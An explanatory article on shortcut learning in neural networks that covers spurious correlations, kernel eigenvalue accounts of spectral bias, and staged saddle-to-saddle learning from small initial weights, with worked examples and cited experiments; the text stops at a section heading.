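# Shortcut learning by gradient descent: why simple correlations are fitted before complex interactions

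## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task with a rule that holds on the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, a network might tell cows from camels by the colour of the ground. One explanation is that gradient descent, the method used to train practically all neural networks, tends to fit cues that predict the answer on their own before it fits rules that combine several parts of the input. The network may then keep depending on those cues. Researchers have reported this order in image classifiers, language models and small artificial problems where they can calculate every quantity, but they have also reported exceptions.

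### Labels, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for "cow". It is built from units, also called neurons, which each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and apply a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The common ReLU unit, for example, replaces negative sums with zero.

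Training requires examples paired with the right answer, called the label. With two classes, it is convenient to write the label as +1 or −1. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f)), where f is the network's score and y is the label. If the score is 0, the loss is 0.69. If the score is 2, the loss is 0.13 when the label is +1 and 2.13 when it is −1.

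For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by subtracting the learning rate times the gradient. With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of −0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.54. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this many times, each time on a small random batch of examples. The procedure makes no reference to what the task is supposed to be about, so any change of weights that lowers the loss counts as an improvement.

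### The cow on the sand

The standard illustration is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore reach a low training loss by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach as a camel.

The scenario is invented, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) documented a similar real case. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing wildlife. Its error was 19% on new pictures from the training locations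 and 41% at other locations in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these errors to 8% and 20%, so the surrounding scenery is at most part of the reason for the higher error at new locations.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can compute and use for its prediction, such as a green lower half or an outline with horns. The *core feature* is the feature or rule that determines the label and keeps doing so when conditions change. In the cow example, it is the shape of the animal. A *context-level cue* is a property of the input as a whole that predicts the label by itself, such as the background behind the cow. In text, the cue can be the topic, the format, or the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that precedes a user's messages to a language model.

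A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as a correlation that we do not expect to hold in the future as it did in the past. In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, compared with 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies between them, which is a reason to distrust it.

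A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training distribution (the source of the training examples) but fails when a spurious correlation it relies on no longer holds. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A shortcut works on both, so an ordinary test set does not expose it, but only the intended solution also works on data that differ systematically from the training examples.

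They demonstrated the difference with a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape. Shape would have worked equally well in training, but nothing in the pictures indicated that it was the rule the experimenters intended.

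*Interaction order* is the number of input features you must combine to predict the label. Order 0 is a constant output. If 70% of the photographs show cows, always answering "cow" is right for 70% of them. Networks seem to start at order 0. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that early outputs approach the average label whatever the input. Order 1 uses a single feature, and order 2 or more is an interaction between features. The order depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are picture halves, the position rule for stars has order 2, since neither "top" nor "right" predicts anything alone. If they are pixels, the rule has order 1, since one bright spot in the top right corner is enough.

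### An example small enough to calculate

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a problem with the same structure as the cow example, but without images. Every input is +1 or −1. The label is y = −x1·x2, so it is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they agree. This function is called *exclusive-or*, or XOR. *Parity* extends it to the product of k inputs, where no smaller subset predicts anything. A third input, x3, equals y with probability 1 − λ and −y with probability λ, where λ is between 0 and ½. The remaining inputs are coin tosses unrelated to the label.

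In this problem x3 corresponds to the grass and the product x1·x2 to the shape of the animal. With λ = 0.1, forty typical examples look like this:

| x1 | x2 | Label y | Examples with x3 = +1 | Examples with x3 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 9 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 9 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 9 |

Each of these quantities averages 0 and has absolute value 1, so the correlation of an input with the label is the average of their product. For x1 that product is x1·y = −x1²·x2 = −x2, which averages 0. The table shows this too, since ten of the twenty examples with x1 = +1 have the label +1 and the other ten have −1. By symmetry, x2 also has correlation 0 with the label.

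The third input agrees with the label in 36 examples and disagrees in 4, so its correlation with the label is (36 − 4)/40 = 0.8, or 1 − 2λ in general. The rule "answer x3" is right 90% of the time. Adding x1 does not improve it, because x3 is equally accurate for either value of x1. Only the product −x1·x2 gets all 40 examples right.

The 36 examples in which x3 agrees with the label form the *majority group*, and the other 4 form the *minority group*. The rule "answer x3" scores 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. If x3 is made random, its accuracy drops to 50% overall, while the product rule stays at 100%. A small λ means a strong spurious correlation. Some papers define λ the other way round, as the share of examples in which cue and label agree.

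### Where the idea comes from

The finding that networks fit easy patterns first is older than the name "shortcut learning". Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training pictures in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they memorised the noise. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks in training with linear classifiers, which only add up weighted inputs. On one CIFAR-10 task, at the end of the first phase of training, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information the network's predictions gave about the label, compared with 31% for a random classifier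 with the same performance. Both papers presented this order of learning as a benefit that helps explain why very large networks generalise at all. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues collected examples of failures, from networks that missed cows in unusual places to a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital had taken the scan, and named the common pattern shortcut learning. They noted that parts of it had long been known as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect.

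### Order, suppression and lasting reliance

Together, these findings suggest that the network fits the simple cue first, that this delays learning of the complex rule (suppression), and that the finished model therefore relies on the cue. Each of these claims needs its own test. Following both features through a single training run tests the order. Comparing how long the network takes to learn the complex rule with and without the cue tests for suppression. Testing for lasting reliance requires the finished model and data where the cue no longer predicts the label.

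A network could learn the simple feature first without suppressing the complex one, because different units could learn the two independently, each at its own speed. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested for suppression on Boolean data of the kind described above by measuring how long a two-layer network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core function. The time grew when the spurious feature was simpler or, past a threshold, more strongly correlated with the label. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay, so suppression does not require the spurious feature to be learned much earlier. In some of their tasks the network learned both features at the same time, so the order is not always clear.

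Suppression also does not imply lasting reliance, because the delay can end. Qiu and colleagues' network still learned to fit the core function perfectly when given unlimited fresh data, even though the cue agreed with the label 99% of the time. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD leaves the network wrong on nearly the whole minority group, but only for a limited training time and for a λ that shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In their simulations with a larger, fixed λ, the network later learned the exclusive-or.

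In those simulations, some units continued to represent x3, but this doesn't establish that the network relied on it. A network can represent the background of a picture and barely use it to determine the answer. Keeping what a network learned early can even help. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks kept the early linear classifier until the end of training, and they consider this one reason the networks perform well on new data.

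The outcome depends on the optimizer as well as the data. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with SGD on Boolean data relied heavily on the simple spurious feature, while networks trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, made more use of the core feature. Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis therefore overstated the case when they wrote in *Shortcuts*, a popular summary published in The Gradient in 2020, that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution".

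### What counts as simple

*Simplicity bias* is the general name for the tendency of trained networks to fit or prefer simple functions. It has no agreed yardstick. Five are in use, and the running example shows what each one measures:

| Measure | A rule is simple if | "Answer x3" | "Answer −x1·x2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow variation | its output changes little as the input changes | one input can flip the answer | either of two inputs flips it |
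| Interaction order | it combines few features | 1 | 2 |
| Order of data statistics | class averages reveal it | x3 averages +0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other | averages are equal; only the correlation of x1 with x2 differs |
| Number of units | a small network can compute it | 2 ReLU units | 4 ReLU units |
| Description length | a short formula or program states it | one symbol | a product with a sign |

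All five measures rank x3 as the simpler rule, but they can easily disagree on other functions. The function sin(50·x1) uses a single feature but varies very fast. A label that depends on whether x1 is far from zero in either direction also uses a single feature, but the classes can have the same average and differ only in spread. Interaction order is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Qiu and colleagues point out that gradient descent learns a staircase function, built from x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 and so on, far more easily than the product of the same inputs alone.

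Two of the measures have research programmes named after them. *Spectral bias* is the tendency to fit slowly varying components of a function before rapidly varying ones. *Distributional simplicity bias*, a term from *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), is the tendency to use low-order statistics of the data, such as averages and pairwise correlations, before higher-order ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues stress in *Position* (2026) that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other, since spectral bias describes the function the network computes and distributional simplicity bias describes the data. A bias towards simplicity may also be present before training, because random networks often favour simple functions. Das, Beneventano and colleagues ask in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) how much of that bias survives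 training.

In this literature, a low-frequency function is one that varies slowly. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, define it as varying globally without local fluctuations. "Frequency" here does not refer to how often a pattern occurs in the data, though that also matters, since common patterns tend to be learned early and rare ones late. For instance, the predictions of language models first track how often single tokens (words or pieces of words) occur, then pairs, then triples. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the real bias may be toward common patterns, and that these merely happen to be the slowly varying, low-order ones.

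*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) distinguishes the frequency of an image from the frequency of the learned function. A photograph of a zebra is full of high-frequency detail, but a classifier that gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of it is a low-frequency function near that photograph.

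## Fixed features: why smooth and low-order components are fitted fastest

The simplest explanation for the order of learning applies to networks so wide that training hardly changes any single weight. Such a network keeps the features it had at the start and only changes how it combines them. With squared error, one formula describes the whole course of training.

### How a fixed kernel splits the error

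A gradient step on one example also changes the network's output on other inputs, because the network uses the same weights for every input. The *neural tangent kernel*, K(x, x′), measures this effect. It is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs at x and x′ with respect to the weights. When it is large, a step on x′ changes the output at x a lot. The kernel normally changes as the weights change, but in very wide networks under suitable scaling it stays fixed.

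Let the loss be half the squared error, (f − y)²/2, summed over the training examples, and let the steps be so small that training time t runs continuously. Write r for the list of remaining errors, y − f. Each example moves every output in proportion to its own error, so

dr/dt = −η·K·r

where η is the learning rate and K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples.

This equation couples the errors on all the examples, but writing r as a sum of eigenvectors of K separates it into one independent equation per eigenvector. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors that shrinks during training without changing shape. Its eigenvalue, λ_k, sets how fast it shrinks, so a component that starts with size c_k has size c_k·exp(−η·λ_k·t) at time t. An *eigenfunction* is the equivalent for a distribution of inputs instead of a finite list. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards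 Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that the training of neural networks separates along the kernel's eigenfunctions in this way.

For example, suppose there are two training examples, and K is 2 between each example and itself and 1 between the two. If their errors are equal, each example's step also reduces the other's error, and the eigenvalue is 2 + 1 = 3. If their errors are opposite, the steps partly cancel, and the eigenvalue is 2 − 1 = 1. The network therefore fits what the two labels have in common three times as fast as it fits the difference between them. If the labels are 1 and 0, both outputs start at 0 and η is 1, the second output is correct at first but rises to 0.19 before returning to 0.

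The components shrink independently, so fitting a fast one does not slow down a slow one. For features that are separate eigenfunctions, the model therefore predicts that some are learned before others, without any feature suppressing another.

### Slow waves before fast ones

It is easiest to see why slowly varying functions have large eigenvalues when the inputs lie on a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them. The eigenfunctions are then waves with frequency k, the number of cycles around the circle. A gradient step on one example shifts the output at that angle and, by a smaller amount, shifts it in the same direction at nearby angles. When the error is a slow wave, neighbouring examples have errors of the same sign and their effects add up, whereas the errors in a fast wave change sign over short distances, so the effects largely cancel.

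In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) explain that the eigenvalues of a ReLU network's kernel fall as 1/k², where k is the frequency, because the kernel has a sharp peak where the angle between the inputs is zero. A wave of frequency 50 therefore takes about 100 times as long to fit as one of frequency 5. They computed the eigenvalues for networks of depth 2, 3, 5 and 10 and found exponents between −1.980 and −1.989. Greater depth raised all the eigenvalues but barely changed the exponent, so adding layers to a fixed kernel does little to reduce how much longer high frequencies take to fit than low ones.

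The preference for low frequencies also depends on the representation of the input. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes a toy case in which a first layer turns a single number into waves whose frequencies centre on a chosen value instead of zero. The network then learns frequencies near that value before low ones. On this account, the network is biased towards the directions in which the data vary most, and it learns low frequencies first only when they correspond to those directions.

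### Single features before pairs and triples

For inputs of +1 and −1, interaction order takes the place of frequency. The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the number of inputs on which two examples agree, so every input affects it in the same way. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, proved that when the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the eigenfunctions are the constant function, the individual inputs, and the products of two or more distinct inputs. All products of the same order have the same eigenvalue.

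Counting the features of each order then gives a rough estimate of the speeds. The eigenvalues add up to a fixed total, the kernel's value for an input paired with itself. With 100 inputs there are 100 single features, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If each order receives a comparable part of the total, split evenly among its members, the network fits a pair about 50 times more slowly than a single feature, and a triple about 1,600 times more slowly. If 1,000 steps remove 99% of the error on a single feature, a pair needs about 50,000 steps and a triple about 1.6 million.

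Yang and Salman's results support the scaling but not the equal shares. For a large number of inputs d, the eigenvalue at order k falls as 1/d^k, as the count suggests. The share of each order, however, depends on the network. Inserting the formula that Ganguli and Constantinescu use for ReLU networks with trainable biases into Yang and Salman's theorem gives these values for one hidden layer:

| Order | Products of 100 inputs | Slowdown with equal shares | Actual share of the total | Resulting slowdown |
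|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 44% | 1 |
| 2 | 4,950 | about 50 | 16% | about 140 |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 1,600 | 1.8% | about 40,000 |

Assuming equal shares greatly understates the gap for this network. Without the biases, the share of order 3 is exactly zero, so the fixed kernel cannot learn a product of three inputs. The constant has 27% of the total to itself, so it is learned about 60 times faster than a single feature. This agrees with what Rubruck and colleagues observed, that outputs approach the average label early in training.

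Eigenvalues need not fall steadily with order in every network. Yang and Salman prove only that they never rise from one even order to the next, or from one odd order to the next. They also give an extreme case, a 32-layer network with an S-shaped activation function and large initial weights. If you train only its last layer, all odd orders have the same eigenvalue, so a single feature is fitted no faster than a product of three.

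The argument also assumes that the inputs are independent, which a spurious correlation violates. In the exclusive-or example, x3 agrees with −x1·x2 in 90% of cases, so neither is an eigenfunction by itself. Fitting x3 removes part of the error that would otherwise drive the network to learn the product. It can therefore partly suppress learning of the product even with a fixed kernel, although each eigenfunction is still fitted independently of the others.

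### The experiments on spectral bias

In 2018, two groups independently observed that networks fit low frequencies before high ones. Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They used 200 evenly spaced points and 80,000 steps of full-batch Adam, and measured the frequencies in the output every 100 steps. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so the order did not simply follow the size of each component.

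They also added waves as noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise harmed the network's performance on clean labels. With high-frequency noise, performance peaked early and then declined, because the network learned the true labels before the noise. In a third experiment, the inputs lay on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The bias weakened as the number of petals increased, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a winding curve.

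In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) trained a network on the target sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x, rounded to multiples of 2. The highest-frequency component again had the largest amplitude, yet the network still fitted the main frequencies from low to high. They called this the *frequency principle*. The pattern was hard to see when the initial weights were large. In one test with large initial weights, the network's output fluctuated strongly from the start, and after training it still fluctuated between the training points.

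Images have far too many possible frequencies to measure them all. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) therefore averaged each label with those of similar images to obtain a smooth part, and treated the rest as the high-frequency part. When they trained VGG16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the error on the smooth part fell much faster. They used the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, so the order is not specific to squared error. The paper also links frequency to interaction order. Parity is a high-frequency function because flipping any one of its inputs flips the label, and networks generalise badly on it.

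Later work proved the bias toward low frequencies, first for two-layer networks with evenly distributed inputs and then for uneven distributions, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). Fridovich-Keil measured the bias in modern classifiers on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class, so a preference for low frequencies everywhere is a poor description of what makes a classifier good.

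The bias also appears with optimizers other than plain gradient descent. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports it for L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which choose their steps using estimates of the loss's curvature.

The strength of spectral bias depends on the activation function, but the literature disagrees about which functions weaken it. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) says the bias is weaker with piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, because their kinks make it easier to represent functions that are not smooth. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) instead lists powers of ReLU and smoothed variants among the choices that reduce it.

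### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies the kernel account to data that contain shortcuts, unlike the sine waves and coin tosses. It models the data as round clouds of points, each with a centre, a variance (a measure of its spread) and a weight (its share of the data). The heavy clouds contain the examples that fit the spurious correlation, such as waterbirds in front of water, and the light ones contain the exceptions. The network is linear, so its units apply no nonlinear function.

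Each eigenfunction in this model measures how far an input lies along one direction. If the centres are at right angles to each other as seen from the origin, each centre supplies one such direction, and its eigenvalue is

λ_k = σ² + π_k·m_k²

where σ² is the average variance of the clouds, π_k is the weight of cloud k and m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin. Directions that belong to heavy clouds therefore have large eigenvalues, and the network learns them first.

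Lim and colleagues also calculate how strongly each direction counts in the output once training has reached the lowest possible squared error. This influence is π_k·m_k/(σ² + π_k·m_k²), so at a given variance it also grows with the weight of the cloud. Take two clouds that each hold 45% of the data and two that each hold 5%, all with centres at distance 1. The formulas then give the following ratios between a heavy and a light cloud:

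| Variance within each cloud | Ratio of learning speeds | Ratio of final influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

Tight clouds produce a large difference in learning speed but hardly any difference in the finished model, while wide clouds do the reverse. So even in this very simple model, the fact that a network learned a cue quickly is weak evidence that it still relies on it. Lim and colleagues confirmed part of this with a two-layer ReLU network and four clouds in the plane. The weights of the clouds shifted the boundary between the classes when the variance was large but had no effect when it was very small. They also use the result to argue that a preference for wide margins, a rival explanation of lasting reliance, is not the only cause.

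For larger networks they measured *availability*, or how closely a labelling of the training images aligns with the kernel's top eigenvectors. In one test, a two-layer ReLU network with 256 units had to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits came in two colours, and 95% of the low digits but only 5% of the high ones were red. For this network, the colour labelling had higher availability than the true one. The network learned much of the shape rule, but the colour lowered its accuracy. It reached about 92% on test digits with random colours, compared with over 98% when trained on ordinary digits.

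The evidence from ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, is weaker. Lim and colleagues used a version pretrained on ImageNet and defined the shortcut labelling after inspecting the network's test predictions. In this labelling, only waterbirds in front of water are labelled "waterbird". It had higher availability than the true labels but matched the test predictions only slightly better, at about 83% against 82%. Because it also puts more pictures into the larger class, landbirds, part of its advantage may come from the network's early tendency to give every picture the same label.

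Availability predicted which feature the network relied on in one further test but not in another. On cats and dogs, where fur colour was the spurious feature, pretraining reversed the result, so the true labels had the higher availability and the network relied on them more. In the other test, an untrained ResNet-18 learned from pictures in which the birds were 40% smaller. Labelling by background alone had lower availability than the true labels, yet the network's final predictions were closer to the background labels.

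This model also leaves out interactions. A linear network can only add up weighted inputs, so every eigenfunction in the model has order 1. The result explains why a network learns common cues before rare ones, but the counting argument is still needed to explain why it learns single features before combinations.

### Where the fixed kernel falls short

The number of possible products affects how much data is needed as well as how fast each product is learned. With n training examples, the kernel table has only n eigenvectors, too few to tell all the products apart once there are more than n of them. Ganguli and Constantinescu show that a fixed kernel needs on the order of d^k examples to learn the product of k particular inputs out of d. For four inputs out of 30, d^k is about 800,000.

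They compared a fixed kernel with an ordinary two-layer ReLU network of 512 units, trained with Adam, on exactly this kind of task. An error of 1 means doing no better than always answering 0:

| Inputs | Order of the product | Training examples | Error of the fixed kernel | Error of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 4 | 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
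| 50 | 4 | 5,000 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The trained network succeeds because its units can change what they respond to. Once they depend mainly on the relevant inputs, the thousands of products that involve other inputs no longer matter. The network lost this advantage on smooth targets, which were single low-frequency cosine waves. The two methods did about equally well with few examples, and the kernel was more accurate with 5,000. The fixed kernel is therefore a good model of how networks learn smooth functions but a poor model of how they learn interactions.

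Changing features does not make every interaction learnable, though. Ganguli and Constantinescu also tried a sawtooth function that a narrow deep network can represent exactly. With five or more layers of teeth, none of their training runs did better than predicting the average. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks to reproduce collections of bit strings, some of which obeyed a rule about the parity of the whole string. The networks failed to learn that rule. In a small model of the problem, the gradient shrinks as (1 − 2r)^n, where n is the string length and r measures how much random noise the model adds to each bit. With r = 0.25 and 50 bits, this factor is about 10^−15, which makes the gradient practically zero.

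For interactions of moderate order, the speed of learning depends on how the network learns its features, which the eigenvalues at the start of training cannot predict. When the initial weights are small, the network often learns these features in stages.

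## Growth from small weights: why learning proceeds in stages of rising complexity

A network whose initial weights are close to zero starts with barely any features, so training has to build them. A tiny feature receives a tiny gradient, so it grows slowly at first and then faster and faster. This turns moderate differences in speed between features into separate stages of learning.

### Two weights in a row

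The smallest network of this kind multiplies an input x by a weight a and the result by a weight b, so its output is a·b·x. Let s be the correlation of x with the label, and let x² average 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1, very small gradient steps give

da/dt = b·(s − a·b)

db/dt = a·(s − a·b)

The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. If both are 0.01, each grows at about 0.01·s, and once they have doubled, each grows twice as fast. Both weights therefore grow as e^(s·t) while a·b is far below s. They level off when a·b reaches s, because the remaining error no longer correlates with x.

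Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved these equations for linear networks with one hidden layer and many inputs and outputs. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into pairs of directions. Each pair connects one weighted combination of the inputs to one weighted combination of the outputs, and its singular value s_k gives the strength of the connection. For each pair, the product of the weights in the two layers follows an S-shaped curve, with a long flat stretch, a steep rise and a final level of s_k. If all the weights start at 0.01, their formula gives these times:

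| Strength | Time to reach half the final level | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 34.5 | 22 |

When the direction with strength 1 is halfway to its final level, the direction with strength 0.5 has reached only 2% of its own. With a fixed kernel and the same ratio of speeds, it would have reached 29%.

The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the initial weights already line up with the pairs of directions. Under these assumptions the directions do not interact, so they are learned in order but learning one does not suppress another. The same is true of the eigenfunctions of a fixed kernel. When the initial weights are random, the directions compete for hidden units, but the curves in Saxe and colleagues' simulations stayed close to the formula. A network with tanh units, which apply an S-shaped function,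 behaved similarly, though Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the task.

### How far the strongest direction gets ahead

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, calculated the lead of the strongest direction for small random weights. If the weights start at size ε, their component along direction k is about ε·e^(s_k·t) early in training. The strongest component reaches size 1 at time t = ln(1/ε)/s1. Inserting this time into the formula for the second direction gives its size at that moment:

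ε·e^(s2·ln(1/ε)/s1) = ε^(1 − s2/s1)

For ε = 0.01 and s2/s1 = 0.5, this is 0.01^0.5 = 0.1. The gap depends heavily on both numbers:

| s2/s1 | Second direction if ε = 0.01 | Second direction if ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.00025 |

These values are weight sizes. The output depends on the product of two layers, so a direction with weights of 0.1 contributes only about 0.01. Clear stages require either a clear difference in strength or very small initial weights. If all strengths are equal, the network learns all directions together, as it would with an optimiser that advanced every direction at the same rate.

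### From one saddle to the next

Once the network has fitted the strongest direction, that direction no longer produces a gradient. The other directions produce only a small gradient, because their weights are still tiny. The network is then close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but moving the weights in some directions would still lower the loss. The starting point is also near a saddle, since the gradients for a and b are zero when a and b are both zero.

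Training that moves from one such point to another is called *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes it in a theorem. The time spent near each saddle grows as log(1/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the initial weights, but the time needed to move to the next saddle does not grow as ρ shrinks. Between moves, the network computes the target function without any of the weaker directions.

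Zhang and colleagues extended this account to other architectures by asking when a wide network behaves like a narrow one. Their explanation has three steps.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution, where the gradient is zero, but needs more units to fit the data. In many architectures, adding a unit whose weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. Copying the existing unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the two copies, for example 30% and 70%, has the same effect. So the solutions of narrow networks also exist inside wide ones as points where training can stall. Under mild conditions these points are saddles.

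If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical. A unit with zero weights stays at zero if it outputs zero for every input. In a ReLU network, two units with proportional weights also stay proportional. A network with 100 units can therefore compute a function that needs only two, and if it is exactly in that state, training alone will not move it out.

Real networks start only near such states, so the last step is to explain why escaping a saddle adds just one or a few units. In linear networks, the gap between strong and weak directions makes all units turn towards the strongest direction, so together they act as one unit. In linear self-attention (attention without its usual normalisation), the reason is a gap between units. Each unit multiplies several sets of its own weights, so it grows faster than exponentially, which widens the gap. The simplest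 equation of this type is dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger one reaches 1 at time 99, when the smaller one is still at 0.038. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the smaller one would be at 0.8 when the larger one reached 1.

What counts as simple in this account depends on the kind of layer:

| Layer | Unit | What rises from stage to stage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | neuron | the rank, which is the number of independent input-output directions |
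| ReLU | neuron | the number of kinks, where the slope of the output changes |
| Convolutional | filter that the network slides across the image | the number of different filters |
| Self-attention | head, which combines information from different positions | the number of heads in use |

One ReLU unit can combine many inputs, so the theory predicts that a network learns single features before interactions only when the interactions need more units than the single features do.

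Zhang and colleagues used simulations to test the distinction between the two mechanisms. Extra heads shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them, but extra neurons made little difference in linear networks. Making all the relevant singular values equal removed every plateau after the first in linear networks but only shortened those plateaus in linear self-attention.

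They also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to separate pairs of handwritten digits, with initial weights of about one millionth. The loss fell in two sharp drops, and one more direction grew in the first layer at each drop. For the linear network, the singular value that governs the second plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. The second plateau was longer for 3 and 5, as the theory predicts.

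A saddle can also correspond to a solution that ignores part of the input. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on linear networks with two types of input, where the network fits the output for a while using only the type it learns faster. In linear networks with bias terms, the first saddle can be the constant solution that Rubruck and colleagues observed early in training.

### What is proved

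The proofs of the first two steps cover a broad class of networks, including deep ones. The proof of the third covers only simplified equations that hold near zero in two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues argue heuristically that training then stays close enough to the narrow path to reach the next saddle, and they support this with simulations. They conjecture that ReLU networks have a gap between directions, as linear networks do.

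*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that the later stages occur in some ReLU networks. The proof establishes saddle-to-saddle dynamics when all training inputs are at right angles to each other. It also requires, among other conditions, that no two units start out active on the same relevant examples. Photographs and sentences do not satisfy these assumptions.

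In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that when a deep ReLU network escapes the saddle at zero by the fastest route, the weight matrices of its deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the ratio of the second singular value to the first is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4), so going from layer 16 to layer 256 only halves the bound. The first few layers can have higher rank, and they give a data set where the first layer has rank two. They conjecture that the later saddles follow the same pattern, with the narrowest point inside the network widening at each stage.

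Depth also affects how long smaller initial weights delay the first escape. With two layers, dividing the weights by 10 adds a fixed amount of time. According to Bantzis and colleagues' formula, the same change multiplies the time to escape by about 10 with three layers and by about 100 with four.

Not every network trained from small weights learns in these stages. Tanh units are almost linear near zero, so a tanh network at first develops rank-one weights, meaning that its units have weights proportional to one another. These weights do not stay proportional as they grow, and Zhang and colleagues expect no regular sequence of saddles after that. Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus and eventually remove them.

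Small initial weights sharpen the stages, but networks can learn simple components first without small weights or plateaus. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with intermediate initial weights, the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves a related result for standard random initial weights. When the label depends on a few directions of the input, the error falls in order of the polynomial degree of the label's components, lowest first.

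### Thousands of units in four groups

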